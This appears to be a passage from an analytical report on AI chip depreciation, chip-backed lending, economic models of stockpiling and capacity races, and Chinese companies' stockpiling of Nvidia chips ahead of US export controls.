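Microsoft's range is too wide to be informative, but its annual report can be used to make a rough estimate of the average life. Microsoft's servers, network equipment and software had cost it $132.8 billion by June 2025 and $215.9 billion by June 2026, an average of about $174 billion. Its total depreciation for the year was $34.3 billion. If all of that were for these assets, their average life would be just over five years. Some of it was for buildings, so the true average is probably closer to six, though servers that Microsoft has paid for but not yet switched on make the life look longer than it is.

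In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the book life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, and announced no change for servers. It expects almost no effect on first-year profit, but the change affects how it accounts for leases. A lease counts as capital spending if it covers a large enough share of the building's life, and a 15-year lease now covers only 60%. Microsoft therefore lowered its forecast of 2026 capital spending to about $175 billion, though its investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

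Companies can also assume one useful life for servers in their published accounts and another on their tax returns, where American law now lets them deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year. Microsoft deducts equipment faster for tax than it does in its accounts, and the tax it has postponed this way tripled in a year, to $17.7 billion. The lives used in the accounts are partly a convention, and the managers who choose them benefit from longer ones, at least for a while, because reported profits rise.

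### From six years to three

A $30,000 chip depreciated evenly over six years adds $5,000 a year to its owner's expenses, compared with $10,000 a year over three. In *Lifespan of AI Chips* (October 2025), his first Princeton post on the subject, Kshirsagar applied this calculation to Microsoft, assuming that it spent $40 billion a year on computing hardware. Depreciation on one year's purchases would be about $13 billion a year over three years, or about $6.5 billion a year over six. He calls the difference a subsidy that helps Microsoft supply OpenAI cheaply while the market for AI services is taking shape.

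That sum covers a single year's purchases. The next table shows a company that starts with no chips and buys $60 billion worth every year. The last column is for a company that depreciates its chips over six years but has to scrap them after three and write off the remaining cost.

| Year | Three-year schedule | Six-year schedule, chips last six years | Six-year schedule, chips last three years |
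|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| 2 | $40bn | $20bn | $20bn |
| 3 | $60bn | $30bn | $60bn |
| 4 | $60bn | $40bn | $60bn |
| 5 | $60bn | $50bn | $60bn |
| 6 | $60bn | $60bn | $60bn |

If the chips last only three years, the six-year schedule understates costs by $30 billion over the first two years, and later write-offs make up the difference. This is roughly Cooper's reply to the critics. Managers who choose too long a life will soon have to explain a loss, as Amazon did with its $920 million. The understatement lasts only if purchases keep growing, and so far they have. Microsoft's depreciation rose 45% in one year and 56% in the next.

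The write-off may also come late. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, explains that American accounting rules require a write-down only when the total undiscounted cash that equipment will bring in falls below its book value. Companies usually apply this test to groups of assets. An old chip that earns slightly more than its electricity costs can therefore stay on the books at more than anyone would pay for it, as long as the newer chips in its group earn enough.

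Cooper points out that Kshirsagar's calculation assumes a chip is worth nothing after three years, but a company that plans to sell its chips should first subtract the expected sale price. If the $30,000 chip will sell for $12,000 after three years, the yearly charge is $6,000, only a fifth more than on the six-year schedule. Cooper also notes that when a company shortens a book life, it spreads the remaining cost over the remaining years and leaves past charges unchanged, so the correction comes late. Suppose that after two years the owner of this chip cuts its life from six years to four. It must then charge the remaining $20,000 over two years, or $10,000 a year, whereas a four-year schedule would have charged $7,500 a year from the start.

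### Do chips last two years or seven?

Burry objects that companies lengthened book lives while buying chips on a product cycle of two to three years. He estimates that they will leave out $176 billion of depreciation, an average of almost $60 billion a year. Elder compares this estimate with Morgan Stanley's forecast of the whole depreciation charge at Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet, which is more than $680 billion over four years.

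Kshirsagar puts the useful life at one to three years. For physical wear, he relies on an unnamed Google architect's opinion that chips in normal AI use last one or two years, and three at most. The failure records do not support this. Even if every fault in Meta's Llama 3 run had been permanent, about 70% of the chips would still be working after three years. His stronger argument is obsolescence. Nvidia's GB200, which contains the same Blackwell chips as the B200, runs models four to five times as fast as an H100. He also cites Barclays, which cut its earnings forecasts for AI companies by up to 10% to allow for shorter chip lives, but those shorter lives are also a forecast, not a measurement.

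An older chip can keep earning money after a faster one comes out, because its owner can move it to lighter work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied to critics in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

Cloud companies have kept old chip models in service for a long time. Microsoft rented out machines with Nvidia's K80, a chip from 2014, until 2023, and withdrew a widely used line of V100 machines only in September 2025, more than seven years after introducing it. Individual machines may have had shorter lives, because cloud companies keep buying a chip for some time after its release. The last ones bought may have been only five or six years old when they were switched off.

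Rajgopal thinks the fact that old chips still work does not prove the accounting right. He points out that book value is only one of several ways to value a chip. In March 2026, an H100 bought for $30,000 at the end of 2023 had a book value of $18,750 and a second-hand price of $18,500. But buying the same 8-bit speed as a share of a $37,000 B200 cost about $14,800. By that measure, the book value was about a quarter too high. A fourth value is what the chip is worth inside its owner's business, which outsiders cannot see.

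The critics may be wrong about how long chips last but still partly right about the accounts. Companies write off the same amount every year, but chips lose most of their value early. The chip in the worked example runs for ten years and loses 64% of its value in the first three, while a six-year schedule writes off only 50% by then. The H100's market value kept up with its book value up to March 2026, partly because of a shortage that accountants could not have planned for in 2023.

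Investors have also asked how Microsoft can be sure of six years of income when its customer contracts had an average of only 2.5 years left. According to Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Microsoft's call with investors in early 2026, managers answered that customers had already booked most of the new hardware, and that many GPU contracts cover the chips' whole useful life. This is plausible, because the average includes shorter contracts for other products. A contract that covers a chip's whole life moves the risk of obsolescence to the customer, as long as the customer can pay for six years, and OpenAI accounted for 45% of the contracted revenue.

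### Loans that use chips as security

A company that assumes too long a book life for its chips has to report higher costs later, but a lender that overvalues them may not get its money back. In August 2026 Nvidia announced a plan with Blackstone, Apollo, KKR and other financiers to lend its customers $500 billion. The chips would be collateral, which the lender could seize and sell if a borrower stopped paying. *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), a Reuters report in Gulf Times, describes the plan as modelled on aircraft leasing. Nvidia says its most specialised chips can earn revenue for ten years.

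To reassure lenders, Nvidia offered residual-value guarantees, under which it would pay the difference if the chips were worth less than an agreed amount. Nvidia said that in some deals the guarantee would cover no more than 25%, partly to answer the complaint that it finances its own sales.

Bankers and asset managers told Reuters they doubted chips could serve as long-term collateral. Three bankers outside the original group said Nvidia might have to guarantee every deal, or borrowers would need contracts with financially strong customers whose payments covered the debt. One source said tens of billions of dollars of loans in preparation were likely to have strong guarantees and contracts. Nvidia replied that its computing hardware is "a productive, durable and fungible asset" and that its partners judge each deal for themselves.

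Lenders get better terms by doubting the collateral, and Nvidia sells more chips if lenders trust it. But the terms seem to be moving toward the lenders' view, which is some evidence that Nvidia could not get the money on its own.

To see what worries them, suppose a lender advances 70% of the price of new chips and the borrower repays the principal in five equal yearly instalments. The table compares the remaining debt with the value of the chips, both as percentages of the purchase price. The chip values use the method of the worked example and two rates from the range for yearly improvement.

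| End of year | Debt | Chip value, 30% improvement | Chip value, 49% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 72 | 62 |
| 2 | 42 | 51 | 37 |
| 3 | 28 | 36 | 21 |
| 4 | 14 | 24 | 11 |
| 5 | 0 | 15 | 5 |

At a 30% depreciation rate, the chips are always worth more than the debt. At 49%, the lender would lose money on a default at the end of year two, three or four. If Nvidia's 25% guarantee means 25% of the purchase price, it would raise the lender's recovery at the end of year three from 21% to 25%, still less than the 28% owed.

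Lenders can grow more cautious while rents rise because rent is the price of computing today, but the safety of a five-year loan depends partly on what the chips will sell for in year three or four. Chips bought during a shortage also have further to fall in price. If all chip prices dropped by a third soon after the purchase, the debt would exceed the chips' value for the first three years, even at 30% improvement. High rents help borrowers repay, so fewer should default while the shortage lasts. Defaults are most likely after rents have fallen, when seized chips also sell for the least.

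Lenders judge the borrower as well as the chips. CoreWeave and Nebius own similar Nvidia hardware, but in 2026 CoreWeave paid 5.5 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate on one loan, while Nebius paid 2.5 points above it on another. Many of Nebius's new customers pay for half or more of the equipment in advance, so its lenders depend less on the resale value of old chips.

Nvidia has also talked to insurers about sharing the risk, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Nvidia talks to insurers about loans backed by its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). Under one proposal, lenders to neoclouds would be compensated when seized chips sell for less than the debt. Nvidia has given at least one insurer its own data on how fast its chips lose value. Start-ups already sell similar cover to large chip buyers, and if that market grows, the premiums will be a better guide to expected depreciation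 than book lives. But many large insurers have reached their limit for exposure to AI companies. The risk is also hard to spread, because a better chip or a glut lowers the value of every insured chip at once. A guarantee from Nvidia has the same weakness, since its own sales would probably fall at the same time.

Equipment makers have financed their customers before. During the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, Lucent offered its customers $8.1 billion in loans, and it later wrote off $3.5 billion. Kshirsagar counts 47 American carriers that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. Buyers could get the carriers' fibre cheaply and use it for decades, but he doubts that three-year-old chips would be as useful to buyers after an AI bust.

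All of these lenders assume that the chips will be in use. A borrower who rents out chips can repay the loan from the rental income, and the lender needs the resale value only if that income falls short. Stored chips earn nothing, so a lender would have to rely on their resale value or on the firm's other revenue. A private stockpiler would therefore probably have to pay for most of an idle reserve with its own money, while a government could borrow on its general credit.

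## Models of hoarding and racing

After the oil embargo of the 1970s, economists worked out how much oil an importing country should keep in reserve. A chip reserve would also guard against a supplier that stops selling. The main difference is that the price of a fixed amount of computing usually falls each year, while the price of oil has no such trend.

### Lessons from oil reserves

In *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1977) asked how an importing country could use a stockpile to lower the prices a cartel charges later. They treated an embargo as a special case in which the price is in effect infinite.

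Their simplest model has two periods. In the first, the cartel sets a price, the importing country's citizens buy the oil they want, and their government buys extra to store. In the second, the government releases its store, which reduces demand for the cartel's oil, so the cartel charges less. If both sides discount the future at 5% a period, the cartel charges 3.4% more than its usual price in the first period and 27.6% less in the second. The importing country gains 7.7% after paying for the stockpile. The cartel gains 6.0%, partly because it gets some of its income sooner.

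The government loses money on the oil itself, because it buys high and sells low. Private traders would not do this, which is the argument for a public reserve. Other importing countries get the lower price without paying for it, so each has a reason to let others store the oil. Two equal countries acting separately store less than 60% of what a single buyer would.

Oil costs very little to store. Nichols and Zeckhauser cite estimates of about $1 a barrel to prepare a salt cavern and a cent a barrel each year to run it. In a version of their model with no end date, the importing country builds up a stock more than 30 times what its citizens would use in one period if oil were free. After 50 years it has 83% of this stock, and the threat of releasing it keeps the price far below the usual level. Nobody could do this with chips, since the earliest purchases would be worthless decades before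 the stock was complete.

Ageing makes a large difference even over two periods. Suppose that by the second period a stored unit does only 70% of the work of a new one, as a chip might after a year or so. In the same model, a government facing the cartel's usual price would then store nothing. If the good did not age, the government would store 30% of what its citizens would use at a price of zero. The cartel could still persuade the government to store some by cutting its first-period price by about 16%, and would earn about 4% more over the two periods by doing so. A dominant chip maker might therefore offer discounts to governments that buy for a reserve.

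Oil supply can also fail for reasons unrelated to a cartel's pricing. Teisberg (1981), in *A Dynamic Programming Model of the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, calculated when the United States should fill its reserve and when it should sell. He found that the value of a reserve depends heavily on how far oil supply responds to a disruption. A reserve is less valuable if other producers can soon fill the gap. New chip factories take years to build, so this consideration favours holding chips.

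*Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, an example published by the optimisation software maker GAMS, is a small version of Teisberg's model. In it, the oil market is either normal or disrupted. A normal market has a 20% chance of disruption in the next period, and a disruption has a 50% chance of continuing, so it lasts two periods on average. A disruption removes a tenth of the world's supply, which raises the price from $34.53 a barrel to about $55 if no country releases reserves. Storing a barrel costs 32 cents a period.

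*Optimal Strategic Petroleum Reserve Policies* uses a simpler model in which a reserve fills at one constant rate in normal times and empties at another in a shortage. When adding up costs, it treats the change in the stored oil's value as a gain. For chips, the change in value is usually a loss, and it is the largest cost of holding them.

### Buying a chip a year early

A buyer who will need a chip in a year can buy it now or wait. All amounts are multiples of today's price. A buyer who buys now pays interest at rate r and spends d on repairing or replacing chips that fail. Over the year, the price of the same computing power falls by g. An embargo begins before the year is out with probability p, and V is what the chip is then worth to a buyer who can't get another.

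Buying now costs 1 + r + d in next year's money. If there is no embargo, the early purchase saves the buyer from paying 1 − g for a chip next year. If there is one, the buyer has a chip worth V and would otherwise have had none. Buying early pays if

pV + (1 − p)(1 − g) > 1 + r + d,

which means that V has to exceed

[1 + r + d − (1 − p)(1 − g)] / p.

The same expression can also take the form

(1 − g) + (r + d + g) / p.

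The sum r + d + g is the carrying cost, the yearly cost of owning a chip now instead of buying it later. Buying early is worthwhile only if the chip's value during an embargo would exceed next year's price by at least the carrying cost divided by the chance of an embargo. The carrying cost is like an insurance premium, which is worth paying against an unlikely event only if the loss would be large.

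The next table uses illustrative figures of 10% interest and 5% wear, where the wear figure is a guess at permanent failures. A 30% yearly price fall means chips do about 43% more work per dollar each year, which is within the measured range.

| Expected price change over the year | 5% chance of embargo | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 30% | 9.7 | 2.95 | 1.6 |
| No change | 4.0 | 1.75 | 1.3 |
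| Rises 20% | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.1 |

If prices fall 30% and the chance of an embargo is 20%, buying a chip a year early is justified only if the chip would be worth almost three times today's price in an emergency. If the chance is 50%, it would need to be worth 1.6 times today's price.

The carrying cost is zero when prices rise 15% and −5% when they rise 20%. In the second case, the price rise more than covers interest and wear, so anyone who expects to need a chip is better off buying early even if there is no risk of an embargo. All the figures in the 20% row are below 1.2, the price the buyer would otherwise pay next year. A buyer who foresaw the 2026 shortage would have had good reason to hoard.

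With the oil figures from GAMS, a much smaller price rise justifies storage. If a period is a year, interest is about 5.3% of the price and storage about 0.9%. With the same 20% chance of disruption and no trend in the price, a barrel needs to be worth only 1.3 times today's price in a disruption. The model's disruption raises the price to 1.6 times today's, so storing the barrel is worthwhile. A disruption of that size would not justify storing a chip, because its carrying cost is about seven times as high.

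However, an embargo on chips could easily raise their value by more than 60%. By late November 2026, dealers in China were asking up to 5.8 times the previous year's price for a B300 server. A Chinese buyer who put the chance of such a rise at 20% would have been right to buy early. This comparison is rough because grey-market prices are an imprecise measure and a buyer in 2025 would have had to guess how much prices would rise.

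A chip that works while its owner waits has a much lower bar. If it earns u over the year, as a share of its price, the bar becomes

(1 − g) + (r + d + g − u) / p.

In its first year, the chip in the worked example earned a surplus of about 38% of its price. At a 20% chance of embargo, that income lowers the bar from 2.95 to about 1.07. At a 50% chance, it lowers the bar to 0.85. In a competitive market, a new chip in use should earn about its full carrying cost, so a reserve of working chips would insure against an embargo at almost no cost if the owner could recall them in time and already had a building and staff.

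An idle reserve of chips becomes cheaper to hold as it ages because it has less value left to lose, but its computing power also falls relative to everyone else's.

### Uncertainty and panic buying

The formula assumes that the buyer knows the odds. In practice, buying now also means giving up the chance to learn more first. *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* finds that a firm that can't undo a purchase and doesn't know future demand should hold much less capacity than it otherwise would, even when the uncertainty is moderate. The full cost of a machine then includes the value of the option to wait.

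Huberts and Rossi Silveira (2021) find that faster depreciation makes a monopolist wait for better conditions before investing, though it may then buy more or less capacity. If depreciation is low, a monopolist that invests immediately may buy extra capacity to offset later losses. A stockpiler also has to decide whether to buy extra, since a reserve meant to deliver a certain amount of computing in three years has to start out larger than that amount.

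The option to delay buying chips has value only if the supplier will still sell them later. An embargo would remove that option just when the buyer most wanted to use it, so a buyer who fears an embargo should value it less than a firm that is unsure about customer demand.

Klumpp and Su (2024), in *Stockpiling and Shortages*, studied the toilet paper shortages of the pandemic. When prices can't rise enough to balance supply and demand, people who expect a shortage stock up, which worsens the shortage and encourages others to stock up too. The same market can settle into heavy or light hoarding, depending on what people expect.

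The neoclouds' rush for hardware in 2026 followed much the same pattern. Higher resale prices should discourage some hoarding, but when chips are scarce, chip makers often ration them by queue, and buyers at the front pay the list price.

### Share dilution

If the world's computing power grows G-fold each year and a holder buys no more chips, the holder's share after t years is its initial share divided by G^t. The table starts with a 10% share, ignores wear on the chips, and uses Epoch AI's growth estimates of about 2.5-fold a year recently and 3.3-fold a year over the longer run.

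| Years after the last purchase | Share at 2.5-fold growth | Share at 3.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

To keep its share at the lower rate, the holder has to add one and a half times its existing stock every year. If it instead spends the same amount each year, and a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year while the world's yearly additions grow 2.5-fold, its share of the new chips falls by about 40% a year.

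How much dilution matters depends on what the chips are for. A government that wants to keep its hospitals' AI systems running through a crisis needs a certain amount of computing regardless of what others own, but a company competing to train the best model has to take into account how much its rivals have. Most users are somewhere in between, because the models people consider adequate grow larger as computing gets cheaper.

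### What an embargo does to old chips

A working chip becomes obsolete only because someone can buy a better one, and an embargo stops a country from buying better ones. The country's existing chips still do as much work as before, and they become more valuable there because nobody can replace them. The country still falls behind its rivals, because the rest of the world keeps buying better chips.

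If all production stops, however, for example because a war or an earthquake closes TSMC's factories, no one gets newer chips. Everyone's stockpile then shrinks only through wear, and each owner's share of total compute barely changes.

The next table compares an embargo with a halt. Two rivals start with 100 units of computing power each. In the embargo, the embargoed side loses 5% of its chips a year to permanent failures, while its rival's stock grows 2.5-fold a year. In the halt, both sides lose 5% a year.

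| Year | Embargoed side's power | Rival's power in an embargo | Embargoed side's share of the two | Share if all production stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 95 | 250 | 28% | 50% |
| 2 | 90 | 625 | 13% | 50% |
| 3 | 86 | 1,563 | 5% | 50% |

After three years, the embargoed side has 86% of its original computing power and 5% of the combined total. It can still run every model it could run at the start. Its reserve has failed if the purpose was to keep up with its rival, but not if it was to keep its own systems working.

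If production stopped, old chips would rise in price even if rents did not. In the worked example, a three-year-old chip is worth only $10,710 because the market expects the price of computing to keep falling. If that price instead stayed at its level that year, the chip would earn a surplus of $6,270 a year. If it could run for seven more years with a 5% chance of failure each year, it would be worth about $26,800, or two and a half times as much. Demand would probably keep growing, so the true figure would be higher.

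It is uncertain how long such a stockpile would last. If 5% of the chips failed each year, half would still work after 13 years. At 11%, the annual rate if every GPU fault in Meta's Llama 3 training run had been permanent, half would have failed within six years. Neither estimate accounts for failures becoming more common as chips age. An embargo may also cut off spare parts and repairs, so the embargoed side could lose chips faster than a company with normal support.

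In either case, programmers would keep improving the software for old chips, which is one of the few gains a hardware embargo does not stop.

### Waiting for better chips

A buyer with a deadline faces the stockpiler's problem in a simpler form. In August 2022 Epoch AI published a model of a developer with a fixed budget who wants to do as much computation as possible by a date T. If the developer buys chips at time S and runs them until T, and the computing speed a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate h, the total computation per dollar is

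F = (T − S) × H₀ × e^(hS),

where H₀ is the speed per dollar at the start. Starting later buys better chips but leaves less time to use them. The best compromise is to start 1/h years before the deadline. Epoch AI's estimate of h was 0.281, which gives 42.6 months. At the 41% yearly improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, it would be about 35 months.

Epoch AI used this length as an upper bound on training runs, since nobody should want to run longer. Better algorithms and growing budgets are further reasons to wait, and including them shortens the bound, to 5.4 months in the most demanding version.

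In the model, a buyer with a fixed deadline gets the most computation per dollar by buying chips about three years ahead. Buying six months ahead would deliver only about 39% as much, because the newer chips would not make up for the shorter running time. This assumes the chips run throughout, so it supports buying early and using the chips, not storing them.

The model did poorly when tested against 95 training runs. The longest run lasted six months, which exceeded the shortest bound but none of the others. The average run used a GPU that was 2.5 years out of date and got about half the speed per dollar of the best available chip. If developers were trading time against chip quality, those who started early and ran for longer should have had less efficient chips, but there is no such pattern in the data.

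The model leaves out several things that matter to a real developer. Chips improve in jumps, so waiting a month usually gains nothing. A developer can also keep using its chips or rent them out after a training run ends, so it does not have to charge their whole cost to one AI model. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said they could not plan around hardware progress because it was too hard to predict. Epoch AI later said developers mostly weigh improving a model further against the drawbacks of releasing it late.

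Developers in a race therefore don't seem to wait for better chips, and they train on old ones when those are what they have. This is mildly encouraging for a stockpiler, but the data end in 2023 and include many runs far smaller than today's largest.

### Capacity as a commitment

Some firms build capacity early to discourage rivals from building their own. *Capacity Investment, Preemption and Commitment in an Infinite Horizon Model* (Reynolds, 1987) models two firms that each watch the other's capacity and respond. Each invests less when its rival has more capacity, so each has a reason to build first. Both end up with more capacity than if they had committed to fixed investment plans at the start.

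Eaton and Lipsey (1980), in *Exit Barriers are Entry Barriers*, argue that capital is an effective barrier to entry because it is durable, and that economists had largely ignored this. Equipment discourages a rival only as long as it lasts, so a firm that wants to keep its dominance may have to replace its equipment early, or make it more durable or maintain it better than would be cheapest. Otherwise a rival could enter as the old equipment neared the end of its life, when the firm would have little left to defend.

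This would happen sooner with chips than with steel mills. A rival can see that a leader with a hundred thousand three-year-old chips will soon have to buy again to stay ahead, and that both of them will be able to buy the next generation. The leader's data centres and power contracts last much longer, so they may discourage a rival more than the chips do.

*Preempting Preemptive Investment* (Novy-Marx, 2009) found that building early shuts rivals out only under unrealistic assumptions, including that demand neither grows nor changes unpredictably. Demand for AI computing has both grown and changed unpredictably. A smaller firm can also build just enough to forestall a larger firm's early investment.

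*Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) found that firms fight harder for a lead when capacity decays, even though decay makes the lead short-lived. The paper simulated two firms that sell nearly identical products and add or remove capacity in large units. When capacity lasted forever and neither firm could sell it, the firms did not race. Each knew that any excess would depress prices permanently, so it built up slowly and stopped.

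The firms raced when they could get some of their money back by removing capacity. Total capacity peaked at about six units and then fell to about four, of which the leader had three. Depreciation had a similar effect because it removes excess capacity even when the firms do not choose to. When a firm had a 10% chance of losing a unit in each period, the firms raced even if they could not sell capacity, and they raced harder if they could.

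Above a certain rate of depreciation, the industry also switched quite suddenly from two firms of similar size to one very large firm and one very small one. When the firms' products differed more, the switch required faster depreciation. The leader also kept a "safety stock" of extra capacity, in case bad luck wiped out its lead and restarted the race.

These results come from numerical examples with two firms and a market that does not grow. In the model, depreciation destroys capacity, whereas an obsolete chip still adds to the supply of computing until its owner retires it. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that fast obsolescence will calm a race between AI companies. A company may be more willing to overbuild if it expects its excess chips to be worth little in five years.

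### Stocks and flows in an arms race

Rival states may care about their relative strength more than about profit. The standard model of an arms race comes from the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson. If x and y are the two countries' armaments, x changes at the rate

ky − ax + c,

where k measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival, a is the restraint that comes from the cost of its own weapons, and c is a standing grievance. The other country follows a similar equation. Raine, Burghes and Borrie (2008), in *Arms Races*, suggest that the restraint works over about the lifetime of a parliament. They also explain why the model needs more than reaction and restraint, since with these alone two disarmed countries would never start a race.

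Richardson's equations describe reactions without explaining them. Dagobert Brito's 1972 model gives each country a purpose. Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, set it out in equations. Each country divides its income between consumption and weapons to get the greatest benefit over time, and its weapons stock M changes at the rate

Z − βM,

where Z is spending on weapons and β is the share of the stock that it has to spend each year just to keep what it has. The race can settle at a level where Z = βM, so that all spending goes on upkeep.

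Chips and longer-lasting weapons differ in the rate β. To keep up with new technology, a holder has to replace chips that fail and make up for those that fall behind. With 5% wear and a 30% price fall each year, a chip stock loses 33.5% of its replacement value annually. Keeping $10 billion of computing at current technology would therefore cost a country about $3.4 billion a year, compared with $300 million for equipment of the same value that loses 3% a year.

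The depreciation rate β also determines how long a head start lasts. If one country begins with $10 billion more in chips than its rival and the two then spend equal amounts each year, the lead shrinks by a fraction β each year, regardless of how much they spend.

| Years of equal spending | Lead left at 33.5% decay | Lead left at 3% decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.7bn | $9.7bn |
| 2 | $4.4bn | $9.4bn |
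| 3 | $2.9bn | $9.1bn |
| 5 | $1.3bn | $8.6bn |

If chips lose value quickly, the size of each country's stockpile soon depends on its recent spending. A larger stockpile therefore matters most in a contest that ends within a year or two. Over a longer period, the country that can afford more new chips each year will overtake the other, and a country that stops buying will quickly fall behind.

The arms race in Brito's model settles down only under certain conditions. The model assumes that each extra weapon adds less to a country's security than the one before. That assumption may fail for compute if AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI, since an early lead could then grow by itself. A stock of chips could then matter a great deal even though chips lose value fast. Brito also found that the equilibrium is stable if countries react only to present stocks, but may not be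 if they predict a rival's future purchases from current trends, as AI companies and governments routinely do.

Fast decay also gives power to whoever controls the supply of new chips, because they can weaken a country without touching the stock it already has. If a supplier cuts off a country whose weapons lose 3% of their relative value a year, the country still has 91% of its position after three years. With chips, which lose 33.5% a year, it has 29%.

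This pressure takes time to work. In the first year, the embargoed country loses only about a third of its relative position and almost none of its absolute computing power. A stockpile of 100,000 H100s could still repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in a few months, whatever rivals have bought since. An embargo imposed when a crisis begins therefore comes too late to affect a contest that ends within months, and the country with more working chips has the advantage.

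## Stockpiles that firms and governments have built

Since October 2022 the American government has stopped Nvidia from selling one AI chip after another to China. Chinese companies often saw the next restriction coming and had the money to buy ahead of it, so their stockpiling is the closest thing to a real test of the models. The test is rough because the companies don't publish their inventories and most of the figures come from anonymous sources.

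### Buying ahead of each rule

After each American rule, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China that stayed within the limits, and Chinese companies bought it until a later rule covered that chip too. The table lists the main rule changes and the purchases made around them.

| Date | Change in the rules | Buying |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts the A100 and H100 | Nvidia offers the A800 and H800 instead |
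| August 2023 | – | Four firms order $5 billion of Nvidia chips |
| October 2023 | US restricts the A800 and H800 | Nvidia announces the H20 in November |
| December 2024 | US restricts high-bandwidth memory | – |
| January to March 2025 | – | Firms order at least $16 billion of H20s |
| April 2025 | US requires a licence for the H20 | – |
| July to September 2025 | US lets H20 sales resume, but China discourages them | – |
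| December 2025 | US says it will allow sales of the H200 | – |
| October 2026 | – | Orders for the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker card, pass 6 million |
| 16 November 2026 | US restricts Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres | Firms had tried to reserve such capacity days earlier |

Buyers had time to stockpile chips partly because export rules take time to write. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that the rulemaking process can warn companies of a coming rule, and that temporary licences can let some sales continue after it takes effect. Chinese regulators also helped buyers. When they approved a takeover by Nvidia in 2020, they required the company to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs.

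The 2023 buyers were Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. About $1 billion of their orders was for 100,000 A800s due that year, according to Inquirer's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023). The other $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. The October rule came before the 2024 deliveries, so some of those chips may never have arrived.

The rush to buy chips in early 2025 was larger. The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in three months, compared with Nvidia's total revenue from China of $17 billion in the previous year.

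### How large the stocks were

Nikkei Asia reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had built up about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, over almost a year of buying before the ban. Klotz relays the report in *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs* and values the chips at more than $12 billion if Nvidia delivered them all. The companies had asked for all the chips by the end of May, but the licence requirement cut deliveries short by about a month. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on H20s it could no longer sell.

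The H20 is slow, so a million of them would equal only about 150,000 H100s, or around 1% of the world's computing power at the time. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the ban, equal to about 220,000 H100s, and the figure for a million chips follows from that estimate at a price of $12,000 a chip.

Per unit of 8-bit speed, the H20 cost its buyers about five times as much as the B200 cost American companies. By that measure, the stockpile was already badly out of date when it arrived. But its buyers mainly wanted it for inference, and Nvidia had kept the chip's fast memory while cutting its arithmetic units. Many of the 2025 orders were for a version with the same memory as the Blackwell chips.

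The largest figure for a single company, and the most doubtful, is ByteDance's reported stockpile of about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) of chips. Chen's *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says* attributes the figure to an April 2025 report by the Chinese business outlet Caijing. Tencent reportedly bought about 2 billion yuan's worth of chips from ByteDance in the first quarter, mostly H20s, and Alibaba reportedly bought some too. ByteDance also reportedly offered less than a tenth of its computing power for sale through its cloud business.

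ByteDance called the report untrue. Its supposed stock was worth more than Nikkei Asia's figure for all three companies' H20s combined, so either one of the numbers is wrong or they count different chips. If the sales did happen, Tencent bought only about 2% of the stock.

### How long the stocks lasted

Tencent has talked about its chip stockpile more openly than its rivals. In November 2023 its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that it had enough Nvidia chips to develop its Hunyuan model "for at least a couple more generations", according to BusinessLIVE's *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local*. Tencent planned to keep its H800s for training and move inference to weaker chips. Lau admitted that the US export ban would still hurt Tencent's business of renting chips to cloud customers.

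A month after the H20 ban, Lau again said that Tencent had enough high-end chips to train models for "a few more generations" (Tom's Hardware, *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*). He added that doubling inference efficiency would be like doubling the number of GPUs. In August 2025 he said the company had enough chips for training and would not "go all-in" on buying more (Li, 2025, *Tencent Says It Has Enough AI Chip Stockpile for Models*).

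These statements are hard to check. Lau was reassuring investors, and a "generation" of models has no fixed size. Tencent also kept buying, and its capital spending in early 2025 was almost four times what it had been a year earlier, so nobody can say how long the 2023 stock would have lasted by itself.

Other companies ran short sooner. Fortune (2024) reported in June that Chinese AI companies were rationing use of their services because they lacked chips.

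In 2025 analysts expected the H20 stock to run out in about a year, according to Asia Times. Tom's Hardware's *China tech companies scramble to ditch Nvidia as Washington tightens export controls* reported that industry executives had told the Financial Times their Nvidia chips would keep AI development going until early 2026. Using a chip doesn't use it up, so the forecasts presumably meant that demand would grow to fill every chip by then. Demand was growing fast, partly because Tencent had added the Chinese AI model DeepSeek to its messaging app, WeChat.

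Politics prevented a fair test of these forecasts. The United States let H20 sales resume in July 2025, but Chinese officials questioned the chip's security and urged companies to avoid it. A year later, *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) reported on a Bloomberg survey of 60 Chinese executives. H20s were becoming harder to find, and the executives planned to raise the domestic share of their AI chip budgets from 30% to 46% within a year. They worked at software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, so the survey provides little evidence about the AI developers that did most of the stockpiling.

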